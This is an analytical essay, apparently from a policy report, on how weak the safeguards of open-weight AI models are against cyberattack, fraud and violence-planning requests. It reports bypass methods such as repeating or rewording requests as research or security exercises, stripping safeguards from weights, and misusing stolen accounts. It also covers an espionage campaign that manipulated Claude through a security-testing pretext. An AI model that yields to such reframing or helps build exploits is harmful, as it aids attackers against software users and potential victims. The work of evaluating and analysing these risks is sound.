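Hackers often don't need to strip a model's safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

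The safeguards on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, were similarly easy to get past. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of other Chinese models had broadly similar results.

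Refusals may be this weak partly because security teams need much the same code as criminals. Stripping such a model's safeguards saves an attacker only a few repeated or reworded requests, so the cost of stripping them hardly matters. The danger depends much more on how good the best open-weight model is at hacking.

### How long defenders have

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

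The testers used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short exercises, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out how a finished program functions. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight called for someone with at least ten years' experience. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

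| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently supports the shorter figure for GLM-5.2, as it also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on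 cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind, but it used a different set of tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has widened again.

The lag gives defenders time because the owner of a closed model can let trusted people use it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can have the same ability without the safeguards. The time available is roughly:

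defenders' time = lag + time needed to strip the open-weight model

Suppose the lag is 120 days. The 90 minutes that Weidmann needed to remove Gemma 4's safeguards would lengthen the defenders' time by about 0.05%. A defence that took a skilled team two weeks to remove would lengthen it by 12%. Raising the computing cost of removal from one dollar to ten would make no difference to the defenders' time. If a model doesn't refuse in the first place, removal adds no time.

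Developers have more influence over the first term. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders as much time as the imaginary two-week defence would, even if the safeguards turned out to be weak.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking by removing related material from its training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because a model can trail the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. Early test results suggest that K3.1 Pro may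 be better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits despite the cuts.

The closed model Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April. By December, two closed OpenAI models had also solved a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. If open-weight models still lag closed ones by four to seven months, one could do the same by about the middle of 2027.

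### What Kimi K3 could do

In the joint evaluation, K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. The evaluators used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any program.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
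|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that led to running any program, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

The evaluators turned off the American closed models' outer safeguards, so the last column shows what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

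The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. K3 started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The builders had planted a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gets it inside.

In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, somewhat better than any openly available model the firm had tested before, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

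### What a cyberattack costs after the model complies

Running the model is cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models they resembled. Attacking a real target costs more. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish the code for each security fix before users receive it, and the model used these fixes to find the flaws in the version people were still using.

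GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions the researchers tried. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, 400 times the $2.50 Volkov needed to strip the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker wouldn't have had to strip any safeguards, because the researchers described the task as a security exercise and no provider's safeguards intervened.

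The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the work, much as Volkov's price did. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox project in total, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. They spent about the same on Chrome and never broke into it. The most recent Firefox attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The browser's developers fixed it in late October after the researchers reported it, so someone repeating the project now would need to find another.

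An attacker with a working exploit still has to set up a website that investigators can't trace, get the right people to visit it, and use the stolen passwords before their owners change them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to taking control of its network. The Kimi K3 evaluation, run on a simulated network, starts after the second stage, getting in. Booz Allen found that a leading model could now carry out all seven stages against a real network. A criminal with a weaker open-weight model would have to do some of them personally, as well as choosing a profitable victim and collecting the money, which the seven stages don't cover.

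In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open-weight models, uses the Firefox attack to argue that an exploit is only one of several steps. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had noted that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release, and had predicted that attacks would grow faster but that risk would not jump suddenly. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the original view but is less confident in it. The wave is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and reported flaws can be fixed.

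### Fraud

Many fraudulent messages look harmless on their own. A request for a polite email asking customers to confirm their payment details could come from a bank or from someone pretending to be one, and a model can't distinguish the two from the text. A fraudster can therefore get much of what they need from an ordinary model by not mentioning the fraud.

Writing the messages is a small part of the cost of a fraud. Suppose a fraudster wants 100,000 personal messages of 200 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. At $9 per million, the lowest price for Kimi K3 in October 2026, they would cost $180, and a small model would write them for much less. The fraudster also needs the victims' contact details, a way of sending messages that filters won't block, and bank accounts that can receive money without revealing who owns them. Someone also has to keep deceiving the victims who reply. A model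 can do this, so it probably helps most with frauds that involve long conversations.

Stripping competes with several other ways of getting a model to comply.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request to an ordinary model | A few attempts | Better refusals, or a provider that notices the pattern |
| Use a stolen account with a closed model | The account, and usually rewording too | The owner or the provider closes the account |
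| Download a stripped model | A computer that can run it | Removal of every copy |
| Strip a model | For a small one, less than a dollar of computing and a little skill | A strong defence in the weights |

A stolen account hides the attacker's identity and passes the bill to someone else, but the model still refuses and the provider can still see the requests. It is therefore a poor replacement for a stripped model unless the attacker needs a closed model's greater ability. Rewording requests is the closest substitute for stripping, but someone with thousands of requests would save time with a model that never refuses.

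### Documented criminal use

Criminals do use models without safeguards, though there is more public evidence about services for sale than about completed crimes. Lin and colleagues describe earlier research on 212 criminal AI services, which offered phishing emails, fake websites and exploit code. These services ran on only eight underlying models, some of them without safeguards. Lin and colleagues also searched AI tool directories and found 52 web applications that used models without safeguards. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, it would take in about $140,000 a month, and its owner could easily afford to strip a model. However, many of these applications offer sexual role-play, and an active user isn't necessarily committing a crime.

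There is much less evidence linking a stripped model to a particular fraud or break-in. The forum thread that Alice found, in which somebody recommended Heretic for scam calls, is evidence of interest but doesn't identify a victim. The best-known AI-run attack did not need a stripped model. Booz Allen mentions this attack, a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Claude, a closed model, and got it to cooperate by presenting their work as legitimate security testing.

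Few known cases involve stripped models, but this is weak evidence that criminals avoid them, because no company can monitor a model on a private computer and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used.

### Planning violence

In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a charity led by Adam Hadley, published a first test of how models respond to requests from would-be terrorists. It put simple questions to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Two models with their safeguards stripped complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

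The testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded what the model's answer added. This baseline is better than none, but an answer that beats a quick search may only save a patient person some time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information.

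Most of the answers useful to an attacker came from models whose safeguards nobody had removed. The 27 models included the two stripped ones, which raises the overall share of useful answers slightly. If each model gave the same number of answers and every answer from the stripped pair was useful, leaving them out would lower the share from a third to about 28%.

Rewording requests had much of the same effect as stripping the safeguards. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. They made only one attempt per question, but if three differently worded attempts each had an independent 42% chance, at least one would succeed 80% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the next, but for someone who keeps trying, the advantage of a stripped model is clearly smaller than the gap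 between 17% and 100%.

Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Stripping the safeguards therefore makes the most difference for explosives, but the attacker would still have to obtain materials and build a device without being injured or caught. A knife attack needs almost no technical information, so a refusal does little to hinder the attacker.

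The benchmark is a pilot that used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. The group calls the results a conservative minimum because the testers didn't try follow-up questions. That is reasonable for how often models comply, but the results may overstate how dangerous the answers are, since nobody tested whether a person could act on them. The benchmark also included only two stripped models, which is too few to represent the thousands available.

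The group has also recorded more than 30 real cases in which AI assisted a terrorist plot, an extremist act or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots, and a link doesn't mean that an attack would have failed without AI. Attackers can use ordinary chatbots. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups getting around the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks.

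Some terrorism researchers expect AI to change less than these figures suggest. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and adaptable tools. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke also object to the assumption that violent extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully.

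Hadley accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. A stripped model on a private computer is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can watch the conversation or withdraw the service, so it is the kind of tool that terrorists prefer. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to use stripped models, but it doesn't show that the models would enable attacks that were impossible before. More efficient planning can still lead to deaths if one person can do what used to take several, or finish before the police notice.

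### Who would a higher price deter?

A refusal is most of the barrier when the model's output is itself the harm, as with abuse imagery, threats or extremist propaganda. The user has nothing left to build and often only has to send the result to someone. But a small, old model is good enough to cause these harms. Stripped copies of such models are already on people's computers, so making the next model harder to strip would protect few victims.

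The safeguard could do more to stop people who act on impulse and want help from a particular model. Gizmodo describes tests in which researchers asked ordinary chatbots for help with planning violence. Claude did best, refusing to give usable help in 49 of 72 cases. In one, it recognised a pattern in questions about revenge, school stabbings, a particular school and where to buy knives, and suggested sources of help. Someone in a crisis may stop there. A person who has already installed a stripped model would probably get an answer, but few people in a crisis will spend an evening setting one up. If a ready-made copy takes five minutes to download, the work of making it deters only the person who would have published it.

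For hacking, newer models matter much more, so the cost of stripping them could matter too. It doesn't at present, because models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 comply with most requests as they are. If their developers fixed this, attackers would have to strip a model or find a stripped copy. By the earlier estimate, twenty failed attempts on a model of K3's size cost about $1,400. That would add 3% to the computing bill of a criminal group planning 50 attacks at $1,000 each. A defence that made stripping ten times as expensive would add 28%, which the group might well accept if the attacks were profitable. Faced with the same defence, an amateur who wanted to try a single attack would have to pay $15,000 instead of $1,000, and would probably give up unless the group shared its copy.
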